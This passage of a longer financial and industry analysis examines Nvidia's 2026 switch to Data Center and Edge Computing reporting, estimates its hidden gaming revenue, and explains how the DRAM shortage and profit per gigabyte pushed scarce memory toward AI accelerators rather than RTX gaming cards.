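Investors could not see that effect directly because Nvidia replaced its old list of markets with two, Data Center and Edge Computing, when it published its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 in May 2026. Edge Computing covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile network equipment, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia results for the first quarter and Fiscal 2027*, published by the graphics market research firm Jon Peddie Research.

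"Edge computing" usually means processing data close to where it is used, instead of in a distant data center. Nvidia applies the term to nearly everything it sells outside data centers, so gaming PCs and the computers in self-driving taxis now appear in the same figure.

The new Edge Computing line is easy to compare with the old ones. Nvidia restated two earlier years in the new format, and Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) checked those eight quarters. In all of them, Edge Computing equaled the sum of four old lines: gaming, professional visualization (mainly graphics for workstations), automotive, and a small remainder called "OEM and other". Nvidia did not move any revenue between these lines and the data center line, so outsiders can still follow the combined total back to FY16, but they can no longer see how much of it comes from gaming or each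 of the other three.

According to Blackwood, Nvidia said it made the change because the new structure "better reflects its current and future growth drivers". That explanation fits the other half of the change, which splits data center revenue between hyperscale customers (the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and a group Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. A breakdown of a $75 billion business matters more to investors than a breakdown of one that brings in $6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment* presented the change as further evidence that AI and data center hardware had become Nvidia's main business.

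In August, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from the second data center group to the hyperscale group and revised the earlier quarters to match. The revision raised the first-quarter hyperscale figure from $37.9 billion, as Tom's Hardware had reported it in May, to $43.1 billion in NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and lowered the other group's figure by the same amount. That one customer therefore accounted for about $5.2 billion of revenue in three months, more than Nvidia's entire gaming business brought in during its best quarter on record.

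The stated reason does not explain why Nvidia had to stop reporting gaming revenue separately. It had for years reported automotive revenue separately, although that was only $592 million in the October 2025 quarter, one-seventh of gaming revenue. The change also came one quarter after Nvidia warned that gaming sales would suffer, and it removed the figure that would have shown a decline. The timing is suggestive but proves little about motive, because companies normally change their reporting formats at the start of a fiscal year.

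### Why the "Graphics" segment is not gaming either

Nvidia's regulatory filings contain another figure that looks like a substitute for the lost gaming line. US accounting rules require listed companies to report results by the segments their top management uses to run the business. Nvidia has two segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics, and kept both after May 2026.

Nvidia divides its revenue into segments by type of product, and into markets, Data Center and Edge Computing, by where customers use the product. Its annual filings have defined the Graphics segment to include GeForce cards, workstation GPUs, GeForce NOW, software for running virtual desktops on servers, and entertainment systems for cars. Computers for self-driving cars and robots are in the Compute & Networking segment but count toward the Edge Computing market.

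Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia's Graphics revenue was higher than its Edge Computing revenue in the first quarter of FY27, and took this as a sign that Nvidia's graphics products now fall under several markets. A year earlier, Edge Computing revenue was the higher of the two, according to Nvidia's commentary. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter ended | Graphics | Edge Computing | Graphics minus Edge Computing |
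|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5,412 | 5,647 | −235 |
| April 2026 | 7,065 | 6,369 | 696 |
| July 2026 | 7,922 | 7,198 | 724 |

GeForce cards and most workstation GPUs fall under both headings, so they cancel out in the subtraction. The remaining $724 million in the July 2026 quarter equals Nvidia's sales of graphics products to data centers minus its sales of compute products for cars, robots and other uses outside data centers. Since Nvidia does sell computers for cars and robots, its Graphics segment must have sold more than $724 million of products to data centers.

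The amount has probably grown quickly, because the difference was negative a year earlier and there is no sign that Nvidia's car and robot business has shrunk. Graphics revenue rose 46% in the year to the July 2026 quarter, but some of that increase came from data center servers rather than gaming.

### FY27 so far

Edge Computing revenue has grown in every quarter of FY27, but its share of total revenue has fallen each time. The third-quarter total comes from *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

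| Quarter ended | Data Center | Edge Computing | Total | Edge Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | 75.2 | 6.4 | 81.6 | 7.8% |
| July 26, 2026 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 96.2 | 7.5% |
| October 25, 2026 | 107.6 | 8.2 | 115.8 | 7.1% |

Data center revenue increased by $18.6 billion between the second and third quarters, more than gaming's revenue for all of FY26.

Edge Computing revenue in the second quarter was 27% higher than a year earlier. NVIDIA attributed the growth to strong sales of workstations with Blackwell GPUs, partly offset by slower sales of consumer PCs, which it blamed on high prices for memory and complete systems. This is the company's clearest statement about its gaming business since it stopped reporting gaming revenue, and it implies that the consumer business weakened while total Edge Computing revenue grew.

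Some of these workstations are themselves AI products. Nvidia counted the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, under professional visualization when it went on sale in 2025. NVIDIA (2026) listed the DGX Station for Windows, which runs AI agents on a desktop, and software for running AI models on RTX products among its second-quarter Edge Computing highlights. AI has therefore contributed to growth in Edge Computing as well as in data centers.

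In the third quarter, Edge Computing grew faster, by about 42% from a year earlier, but graphics card sales had not necessarily recovered. Edge Computing also includes RTX Spark, and PC makers needed those chips before the first machines went on sale in October. Those purchases, or continued demand for workstations, could have raised the total without any increase in GeForce sales.

The fourth quarter will be harder to compare with others because it has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, including the extra week. That week makes the quarter almost 8% longer, so Edge Computing revenue could grow by several percent from the third quarter even if weekly sales did not change.

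### How much of Edge Computing was gaming?

Edge Computing, which includes gaming, brought in $7.2 billion in the second quarter of FY27, the three months to July 26, 2026. Gaming therefore made up at most 7.5% of Nvidia's revenue. Subtracting plausible amounts for everything else in Edge Computing gives an estimate of gaming revenue.

Nvidia last reported separate figures for its other lines for the January 2026 quarter. Professional visualization brought in about $1.3 billion, automotive $0.6 billion and the rest $0.2 billion, for a total of $2.1 billion. If these lines had stayed the same until July, gaming revenue would have been $5.1 billion. But Nvidia said workstation sales were strong, so the other lines probably brought in more and gaming less.

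The company's explanation gives a tighter limit. If consumer PC sales offset part of the growth from a year earlier, they must have fallen over that year. Gaming brought in $4.3 billion in the July 2025 quarter, so it would have brought in less in the July 2026 quarter, and the other lines would have brought in at least $2.9 billion. This assumes that gaming revenue moved in the same direction as consumer PC sales. The estimate could be wrong if sales of console chips rose, or if the company used "slower" loosely to mean that PC sales were still growing, but at a lower rate.

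A lower limit for gaming revenue requires a guess about how fast professional visualization (workstation) revenue could have grown. That revenue rose 74% between the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters, so it could plausibly have doubled over the next two quarters. If it did, and the automotive and remaining lines grew by 25%, gaming revenue would have been $3.6 billion.

| Assumption | Other lines ($ billion) | Gaming ($ billion) |
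|---|---|---|
| All of Edge Computing was gaming | 0 | 7.2 |
| Other lines stayed at their January 2026 level | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Gaming was no higher than a year earlier | At least 2.9 | At most 4.3 |
| Professional visualization doubled from January, the rest grew 25% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Professional visualization tripled from January, the rest grew 25% | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The most reasonable range for gaming revenue is $3.6 billion to $4.3 billion, or about 4% of Nvidia's revenue, compared with 9% a year earlier. The upper end is more reliable because it is based on a statement by Nvidia. The lower end depends heavily on how much workstation revenue grew. If professional visualization revenue had tripled, as in the last row, gaming revenue would have fallen by almost half in a year.

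Within that range, gaming revenue fell by no more than about 16% from the year before. That decline is consistent with Nvidia's assurance that it was still shipping every GeForce model. It fits less well with the rumored production cuts of up to 40%, unless Nvidia was charging much more per chip.

### Intent and lost sales

Nvidia does not publish the prices or quantities behind its gaming revenue. If it sold 20% fewer gaming GPUs at prices 25% higher, that revenue would stay the same, but fewer people would have a new card.

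Reports conflict on whether Nvidia still supplied board partners with memory. If it stopped, part of any decline in gaming revenue could come from partners buying the memory elsewhere. For example, if Nvidia had been selling a GPU with $100 of memory for $500 and then sold the GPU alone for $400, its revenue would fall 20% with no change in the number of cards.

Nvidia has also given two different explanations. In February it cited limited memory, which suggests that it could have sold more cards if it had been able to make them. In August it cited slower PC sales, which suggests that some buyers had decided not to buy. Both could be effects of the same memory shortage, at different times or in different parts of the market. But only the first explanation describes sales lost because Nvidia had too few cards to sell, and a revenue total doesn't distinguish between the two.

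The accounts show even less about Nvidia's intent. Lower gaming revenue could reflect a decision to give memory to AI products, customers' reluctance to buy expensive PCs, or the usual decline in interest as a generation of cards ages. Nvidia disclosed in August that its supply commitments had risen sharply, mainly because of memory, but it did not say how much of that memory was for AI accelerators and how much was for gaming cards. The claim that it deliberately favored AI chips still rests on The Information's unnamed sources.

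Estimating the lost sales would require knowing how many GPUs board partners ordered, how many Nvidia delivered and what prices they agreed. Nvidia publishes none of these figures, and did not do so when it still reported gaming separately.

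## Why memory ran short

The memory shortage behind Nvidia's gaming troubles began in data centers. It reached gaming cards because memory makers can use the same wafers for either market.

### One pool of wafers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. Micron, the smallest of the three, earned $11.98 billion from DRAM in the last quarter of 2025, or 22.4% of the world total, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. That implies a world market of about $53.5 billion. Nanya, a Taiwanese maker, increased its revenue by 54.7% but still reached only $970 million, less than 2% of the market. Taiwan's makers mostly fill gaps in the supply of older types of memory that the big three are phasing out, so they are little help to a company that needs GDDR7.

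A DRAM factory can start only so many wafers a month, and its owner decides how to divide them among several types of memory, including DDR5 (the standard memory for PCs and servers), low-power memory for phones, GDDR7 for graphics cards, and the dies that go into HBM stacks. Wafers used for HBM can't be used for GDDR7. Most of the machines are the same for all these types, so managers can move wafers from one to another over some months, although HBM also needs extra equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies.

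HBM also takes more wafer supply per bit than other memory. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, takes about three times as much wafer supply as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same process. It expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4. The vertical connections and wide interface take up room on every die. Stacking adds waste because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of being stacked correctly, about 11% of stacks would fail.

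Suppose a company starts 100,000 wafers a month, all for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM), and then moves 20,000 of them to HBM. Its conventional output falls by 20%. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5, those 20,000 wafers yield as many gigabytes as 6,667 wafers of DDR5. The company's total output in gigabytes therefore falls by about 13%, even though it starts as many wafers as before.

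The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how many gaming cards could be supplied with the memory capacity used for one accelerator. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has eight 36 GB stacks of HBM, or 288 GB in all, which take as much wafer capacity as 864 GB of DDR5. If GDDR7 needed the same area per gigabyte as DDR5, that capacity would supply 54 graphics cards with 16 GB each. Fast graphics memory needs somewhat more area, and if the difference were 30%, the capacity would supply about 41 cards. Memory makers would not necessarily have used it for GDDR7, so this is the most that gamers could lose to one accelerator.

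New factories add capacity slowly. Micron began building one in Boise, Idaho, in 2023, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. A company that saw the shortage coming in the summer of 2025 could reassign wafers or improve its process, but it could not have a new factory in production by 2026.

### Server memory joined the queue

HBM had been taking up wafers for years before prices jumped, and for much of 2025 the market looked calm. In May 2025, Nvidia began talks with the three big makers about its 2026 purchases. Buyers still had more bargaining power, and early prices for 2026 HBM3E were well below 2025 prices, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. As late as September, TrendForce predicted in its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) that DRAM prices would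 fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than it had previously expected.

The memory market turned in the third quarter of 2025, when cloud companies were installing AI servers faster than expected and began to stock up on DDR5 and plan purchases for 2026 and 2027. An AI server needs ordinary memory such as DDR5 for its CPUs as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its accelerators. The October issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that AI had first raised demand for HBM, and predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, would then raise demand for conventional server memory.

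This second wave changed how much memory makers could earn from a wafer. A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, and HBM costs more to package, so a maker earns more from DDR5 once its price per gigabyte rises above a third of HBM's. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted in late October that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026. GDDR7 then had to compete for wafers with two kinds of data center memory, and HBM makers had a reason to ask for higher prices too.

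SK Hynix said in October 2025, with its third-quarter results, that customers had already claimed all the DRAM it would make in 2026. The December issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that memory makers were holding little stock and strictly controlling output, so their own policy was partly responsible for the tight supply. The largest cloud companies and the leading PC and phone brands had steady stocks. The worst shortages hit companies that assemble memory modules and some makers of business servers. If Nvidia's board partners had to start buying their own GDDR7 at about this time, as Tom's Hardware reported, they entered the market as small buyers when supply was already short.

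Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were still prioritizing AI in the third quarter of 2026. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service, this was why phone memory stayed in short supply and kept getting more expensive even as phone makers cut their orders. Weak consumer demand freed up wafers that the memory makers could use for servers, instead of bringing prices down as it normally would.

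### How far prices rose

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with memory makers to cover a quarter or longer. TrendForce surveys both sides and forecasts these prices. The table shows how much it expected them to rise from the previous quarter.

| Date of forecast | Memory and quarter | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 29, 2025 | Conventional DRAM, Q4 2025 | 8–13% |
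| October 29, 2025 | Conventional DRAM, Q4 2025 | 18–23% |
| November 2025 | Conventional DRAM, Q4 2025 | 45–50% |
| February 2026 | Conventional DRAM, Q1 2026 | 90–95% |
| July 9, 2026 | Server DRAM, Q3 2026 | 13–18% |

The November figure comes from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). If that figure and the February forecast were both right, conventional DRAM cost nearly three times as much in early 2026 as in the summer of 2025.

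The memory makers' revenue suggests that prices at first rose more slowly than the 45–50% forecast for contracts. Total DRAM revenue rose 29.4% in the last quarter of 2025. If the industry shipped about as much memory as in the previous quarter, the average price also rose about 29%. Micron's average price rose only about 17%, the least of the three makers, because it had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals. The forecasts are for new contracts, which take time to replace old ones.

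According to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), several memory makers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices, and some American cloud companies had signed multi-year contracts that limited how much the makers could charge them. The smaller rise forecast for the third quarter of 2026 was therefore not a sign that the shortage was ending. Such contracts keep the average price down but don't protect buyers who lack one.

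There are far fewer public figures for GDDR7. A TrendForce report sold by GII Research forecasts that graphics memory prices will rise over the full year, and that AI will make GDDR7 the main source of growth. But DRAMeXchange's third-quarter review found that demand for GDDR7 had been disappointing. The RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's professional card, had not led to as many orders as suppliers expected, and laptop makers were also buying less graphics memory.

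This suggests that GDDR7 became expensive mainly because memory makers could use the same wafers for something more profitable, not because AI buyers bought up all the GDDR7. A maker that can sell all the server memory it produces has little reason to cut the price of graphics memory when demand for it weakens, because it can produce less graphics memory instead.

### What a 24 GB card would have cost

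In July 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the 3 GB GDDR7 chips needed for the stalled RTX 50 Super cards cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips on existing cards, for 50% more memory. The price per gigabyte was therefore 33% to 100% higher.

A 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 would have replaced the existing card's eight 2 GB memory chips with eight 3 GB chips. If a 2 GB chip costs p, the existing card's memory costs 8p and the new card's would cost between 16p and 24p, an increase of 8p to 16p. At the same price per gigabyte, the increase would have been only 4p.

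Tom's Hardware gave a ratio but no price in dollars, so the table uses three assumed prices for the 2 GB chip.

| Assumed price of a 2 GB chip | Memory for a 16 GB card | Memory for a 24 GB card | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | $160–240 | $80–160 |
| $20 | $160 | $320–480 | $160–320 |
| $30 | $240 | $480–720 | $240–480 |

The RTX 5080 launched at $999. At $20 a chip, the extra memory alone would equal 16% to 32% of that price, before the board partner and the shop added their margins. Earlier Super cards had given buyers more for the same money or less, and at these memory prices Nvidia could not have done that again without accepting a lower profit. The 18 GB RTX 5070 Super would have had six chips, so its added cost would have been three-quarters of the amounts in the table. The existing RTX 5070 started at $549.

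The size of the premium suggests that 3 GB chips were unusually scarce, even for GDDR7. Each cost twice as much as a 2 GB chip, so eight of them, holding 24 GB, cost the same as sixteen 2 GB chips, holding 32 GB. Nvidia could in principle have offered more memory for the same spending on chips by putting 2 GB chips on both sides of the circuit board, as it does on the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, but the board and its cooling would have cost more.

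Professional cards use the same 3 GB memory chips. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and needs 32 of them, enough for four 24 GB gaming cards. DRAMeXchange found that demand for the card was lower than suppliers had hoped, but even modest sales would have used a lot of the supply if few 3 GB chips were being made.

### Nvidia's own purchases

Nvidia was one of the biggest buyers in this market. Its supply commitments, the parts and manufacturing capacity it has agreed to buy in the future, rose 63% in the three months to October 2025, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. They grew from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion three months later, an increase Nvidia attributed mainly to memory. Long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made up most of the total, according to a report by 정 (2026) for the Korean news agency Yonhap, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리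 조달*.

The increase of $160 billion in one quarter was about three times what all the world's DRAM makers had earned in the last quarter of 2025. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's share of the market, because the commitments cover several years and include things other than memory. The dollar total also doesn't show how many more gigabytes Nvidia had reserved, because higher memory prices would raise it even if the number of chips stayed the same.

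Under NVIDIA's schedule, $92 billion of the $279 billion was due in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in FY28, $88 billion in FY29 and the remaining $12 billion later.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the commitments had reached $390 billion by October 25, 2026. Nvidia must have received some of its earlier orders in the meantime, so its new orders exceeded the net increase of $111 billion. Some of the new orders were for bottlenecks other than memory. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* lists deals for substrates (the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system) and advanced packaging. Agreements with Amkor, a packaging company, total nearly $3 billion, a small part of the increase, so memory probably remained the largest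 item.

卜 pointed out in *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that investors can read early orders for memory as confidence in future sales or as a hedge against shortage. Either way, memory that one customer has reserved through 2029 is not available to customers who buy each quarter, who may include Nvidia's own board partners.

In August, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that memory scarcity was "driven in large part by the AI buildout itself". She called it a symptom of the same surge in demand that was making Nvidia grow. Kress has a reason to present a rising cost as a sign of success, but she also acknowledged that Nvidia's main business was helping to cause the shortage the company complained about in its gaming business.

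The shortage also hurt the data center business. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in FY28, but the company expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. Jensen Huang, then still chief executive, told investors that "everybody is really running flat out", according to Fortune (2026). In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, partly because suppliers had offered more, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of that month's investor call.

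Expensive memory also reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. In November 2025 the company aimed to keep its margin in the mid-70% range through FY27 despite rising memory costs. By August 2026 Kress was describing "extreme pricing conditions in memory" that exceeded Nvidia's expectations. She forecast a low of 71% to 72% in the last quarter of FY27, then 72% to 73% in FY28, once higher prices for Nvidia's own products took effect. The company repeated both forecasts in November, although its margin for the quarter just ended was 74.8%, above the 74% it had predicted.

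On expected revenue of about $130 billion, a fall in gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's gaming revenue was probably about that much in the three months to July. The reduction is still mild for a company of Nvidia's size, and its gross margin for all of FY27 would be about 74%, close to the original target.

### What prices can say about Nvidia's choice

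Memory price trends make the reported reason for the pause believable. TrendForce raised its price forecasts steeply in October and November 2025, and in December Nvidia's managers reportedly told suppliers that they were delaying the refresh. Because the refresh's main selling point was extra memory, Nvidia had good reason to reconsider it then.

The most specific figure comes from a July 2026 report that 3 GB chips cost two to three times as much as 2 GB ones. This can help explain why Nvidia kept the cards on hold, but not the original decision, which managers reportedly made in December 2025, when the 3 GB chips may have been much cheaper.

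High chip prices are also consistent with three different explanations for the pause. Nvidia may have had enough GDDR7 for the refresh but used it in professional cards for AI work. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may have made less GDDR7 than Nvidia wanted, in which case much of the decision was theirs. Or Nvidia may have been able to get the chips but decided that too few gamers would pay for the finished card. Nobody can turn a finished GDDR7 chip into HBM, so if Nvidia favored its accelerators over gaming cards, it did so mostly through what it asked its suppliers to make.

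The weak demand for GDDR7 in the third quarter of 2026 is just as ambiguous. Nvidia may have been able to get more chips by then and held back the three Super cards because of cost. But demand was weak partly because Nvidia had not launched those cards, which would have needed a large supply of GDDR7. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many GDDR7 chips Nvidia ordered, how many it received and which products it put them in.

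### When supply might ease

The forecasts below come from companies that sell memory, buy it or study the market. None of these companies has predicted an early end to the shortage.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Micron | Tight supply will last beyond 2026 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | HBM contract prices will rise several-fold in 2027 |
| July 2026 | TrendForce | DRAM will be structurally tight in 2027 |
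| August 2026 | Nvidia | Supply will limit its growth at least until the end of January 2028 |

*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (NewMaxx, 2026) brought the June forecast to a wider audience. The forecast matters for gaming cards because higher HBM prices give memory makers a reason to move wafers back from DDR5 to HBM, which takes three times the capacity per gigabyte. Alongside its July warning about DRAM, TrendForce forecast an oversupply of NAND flash, the memory used for storage.

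Nvidia's forecast gives the latest date in the table, but it covers everything the company buys, including packaging and processor wafers, so memory could become easier to get while something else held Nvidia back. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, said that month that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. These long contracts show that Nvidia wants a secure supply, which it might want even if it expected prices to fall.

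These forecasters also have interests in the outcome. Memory makers can get better terms on long contracts if customers believe the shortage will last, and Nvidia would rather tell investors that it lacks supply than that it lacks customers. TrendForce has less at stake, but it misjudged the start of the shortage. In September 2025 it predicted lower prices for early 2026, and within about two months it had raised its forecast price increase for the quarter then under way from roughly 10% to almost 50%. It could be just as late to recognize the shortage's end.

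The main reason to expect relief is new capacity. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), all three big makers were expanding in July 2026, moving to denser manufacturing processes and bringing new factories into use. A new factory takes many months to reach full output, and its owner can give the first wafers to whichever product pays best, so GDDR7 for gaming cards may be among the last types to benefit even when total DRAM supply improves.

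## Why scarce memory went to AI products

A company short of one input earns the most by prioritizing the products that make the most profit per unit of that input. Ranking products by profit per item can lead it to make the wrong ones. Suppose Nvidia had 96 GB of memory left and could use it for either one professional card that makes $1,000 in profit or six gaming cards that make $300 each. The professional card makes more than three times as much as one gaming card, but the six gaming cards together make $1,800.

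The calculation for each product is:

profit per gigabyte = (revenue − memory cost − other costs of making one more) ÷ gigabytes used

Nvidia gives memory to the product that makes the most profit from it until it has met demand for that product, then moves to the next most profitable use. A gaming card can be profitable and still get no memory if its profit is lower than the opportunity cost, which is the profit Nvidia would give up by not using the memory in the best alternative product. Money already spent on development does not affect this choice, so the RTX 50 Super refresh could go without memory even though Nvidia had reportedly finished designing it.

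Eddie Lin, chief executive of the board partner Gigabyte, described almost this method in an interview at CES in January 2026. "They will calculate how much revenue [each segment] contributes per gigabyte of memory," Lin said of Nvidia in Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte CEO explains Nvidia's potential GPU supply strategy amid crushing memory shortages*. Lin expected Nvidia to keep making both cheap and expensive cards, but fewer of those that bring in little revenue per gigabyte. This was an informed guess by a customer that buys its GPUs from Nvidia, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Lin also said that Gigabyte still received memory bundled with its GPUs, so at least one large partner did not yet have to buy memory separately.

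### Revenue per gigabyte

The card prices below are the list prices that Tom's Hardware used in January 2026. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for its large accelerators, so the last row is an estimate based on its August investor call. On that call, Nvidia estimated its revenue from Vera Rubin, its newest data center system, at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity. Kress also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Filling that site with Vera Rubin would bring in about $170 billion, or about $113,000 per GPU. Each standard Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, according to 李's article *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

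| Product | Memory | Price | Revenue per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB GDDR7 | $429 | $27 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | 8 GB GDDR7 | $379 | $47 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB GDDR7 | $999 | $62 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | $8,500 | $89 |
| Vera Rubin system, per GPU | 288 GB HBM4 | About $113,000 | About $390 |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti show how little revenue extra memory adds on a cheap card. Buyers pay $50 more for an extra 8 GB, or $6.25 per gigabyte. If a 2 GB chip costs more than $12.50, the extra memory costs more than it brings in.

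The RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 bring in the same revenue per gigabyte of memory, but the RTX 5080 has a die half the size and a simpler circuit board. Tom's Hardware therefore expected Nvidia to prefer putting 32 GB into two RTX 5080s rather than one RTX 5090.

The card prices overstate Nvidia's revenue because board partners and shops keep part of them. The Vera Rubin estimate is also too high because it includes CPUs and networking equipment as well as the GPU.

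### Profit per gigabyte

Nvidia doesn't publish its cost per product, so any profit estimate needs assumptions. Suppose Nvidia receives 60% of each card's list price for the GPU and its memory, and the other 40% pays for the circuit board, cooler, board partner and shop. Suppose also that a finished processor costs $150 for the RTX 5080 and $350 for the two cards with the larger die, and that a 2 GB GDDR7 chip costs $20. A 3 GB chip would then cost about $50, the middle of the range Tom's Hardware reported in July. For the data center system, the table uses Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75%, since data centers bring in more than 90% of its revenue.

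| Product | Nvidia's revenue | Costs | Profit | Profit per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | $600 | $150 processor, $160 memory | $290 | $18 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,200 | $350 processor, $320 memory | $530 | $17 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $5,100 | $350 processor, $1,600 memory | $3,150 | $33 |
| Vera Rubin system, per GPU | $113,000 | $28,000 in all | $85,000 | $295 |

The professional card earns 1.8 to 1.9 times as much per gigabyte as the RTX 5080, whether a 2 GB chip costs $10, $20 or $30. The true gap is probably wider, because the 60% assumption puts the professional card's board, cooler and sales costs at four times the RTX 5090's.

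The refresh would have earned Nvidia far less. An RTX 5080 Super with 24 GB would have needed eight 3 GB chips, costing $400 in total. At the old price of $999, the card would have earned Nvidia about $50, or $2 per gigabyte. Nvidia would have had to charge about $1,400 to earn the same $290 as on the existing card, and about $2,200 to match the professional card's profit per gigabyte.

Comparing profit per gigabyte exaggerates the data center system's advantage, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up more factory capacity than a gigabyte of GDDR7. If HBM4 needs four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, and GDDR7 needs 1.3 times as much, each gigabyte of HBM4 displaces about 3.1 GB of GDDR7. Nvidia's profit then falls from $295 per gigabyte of HBM4 to about $96 per gigabyte of GDDR7 that the factory could have made instead. Nvidia's original specification also gave each CPU, which two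 GPUs share, up to 1.5 TB of low-power DRAM. Including that memory lowers the profit to about $58.

Even $58 is more than three times the RTX 5080's figure and well above the professional card's. If gross margin fell to between 71% and 72%, as Kress forecast for the end of FY27, the $58 would drop by only about $3. Accelerators therefore rank first, followed by professional cards and then gaming cards, though the gap is much smaller than it is in revenue per gigabyte.

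So far, this section has treated memory as the only bottleneck. When Nvidia is short of packaging or processor wafers, extra memory does not let it build more accelerators, so it can use that memory elsewhere without reducing accelerator output. Demand also limits how far Nvidia can follow the ranking. DRAMeXchange found that the RTX PRO 6000 had led to fewer memory orders than suppliers expected, so Nvidia could not put all its GDDR7 into professional cards and sell them at $8,500.

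Nvidia has had to save memory in its AI products too. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was testing versions of its future Rubin Ultra accelerator with much less memory because HBM was scarce. Using less memory in each accelerator lets Nvidia build more of them from the same supply, just as it can build more RTX 5060 Ti cards with 8 GB than with 16 GB.

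### What Nvidia can move between products

Accelerators compete with gaming cards for memory when memory makers decide what to produce on their wafers, because a finished GDDR7 chip can't replace HBM on an accelerator.

Professional cards compete with gaming cards for memory more directly, because both use GDDR7. The RTX PRO 6000 uses 3 GB chips on both sides of its circuit board, while the RTX 5090 has 2 GB chips on one side, so cutting RTX 5090 production would free the wrong size of chip for the 96 GB professional card. But the Super refresh needed the same 3 GB chips. One RTX PRO 6000 uses as much memory as four 24 GB gaming cards, which at $999 each would sell for about $4,000 in total, less than half the professional card's price. Tom's Hardware saw this as an obvious reason for Nvidia to skip the refresh at CES.

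The RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 6000 both use the GB202 die, so they compete for processors instead. Under the assumptions above, Nvidia earns $530 from each die used in an RTX 5090 and $3,150 from each die used in an RTX PRO 6000.

A die with too many defects for Nvidia's top professional card, which has 24,064 working cores, may still be good enough for the RTX 5090, which has 21,760. Selling those dies in RTX 5090s doesn't reduce sales of the professional card, so Nvidia has a reason to keep making some RTX 5090s even when professional buyers would take every fully working chip.

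Some of the memory counted as gaming supply also ends up in AI servers. Companies other than Nvidia have been rebuilding GeForce RTX 5090s as slimmer cards with server-style fans for AI machines, according to *NVIDIA* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu.

### Did Nvidia stop making the RTX 5090?

On October 10, 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a leak that Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090, including the variants for China. The leaker, hongxing2020, quoted a notice from an unnamed factory. According to the notice, the top gaming card would be a 24 GB RTX 5080, and the 16 GB version would end. A second leaker, Zed__Wang, agreed and said GB202 dies would now go only to professional and data center cards. Tom's Hardware marked the claim as unverified.

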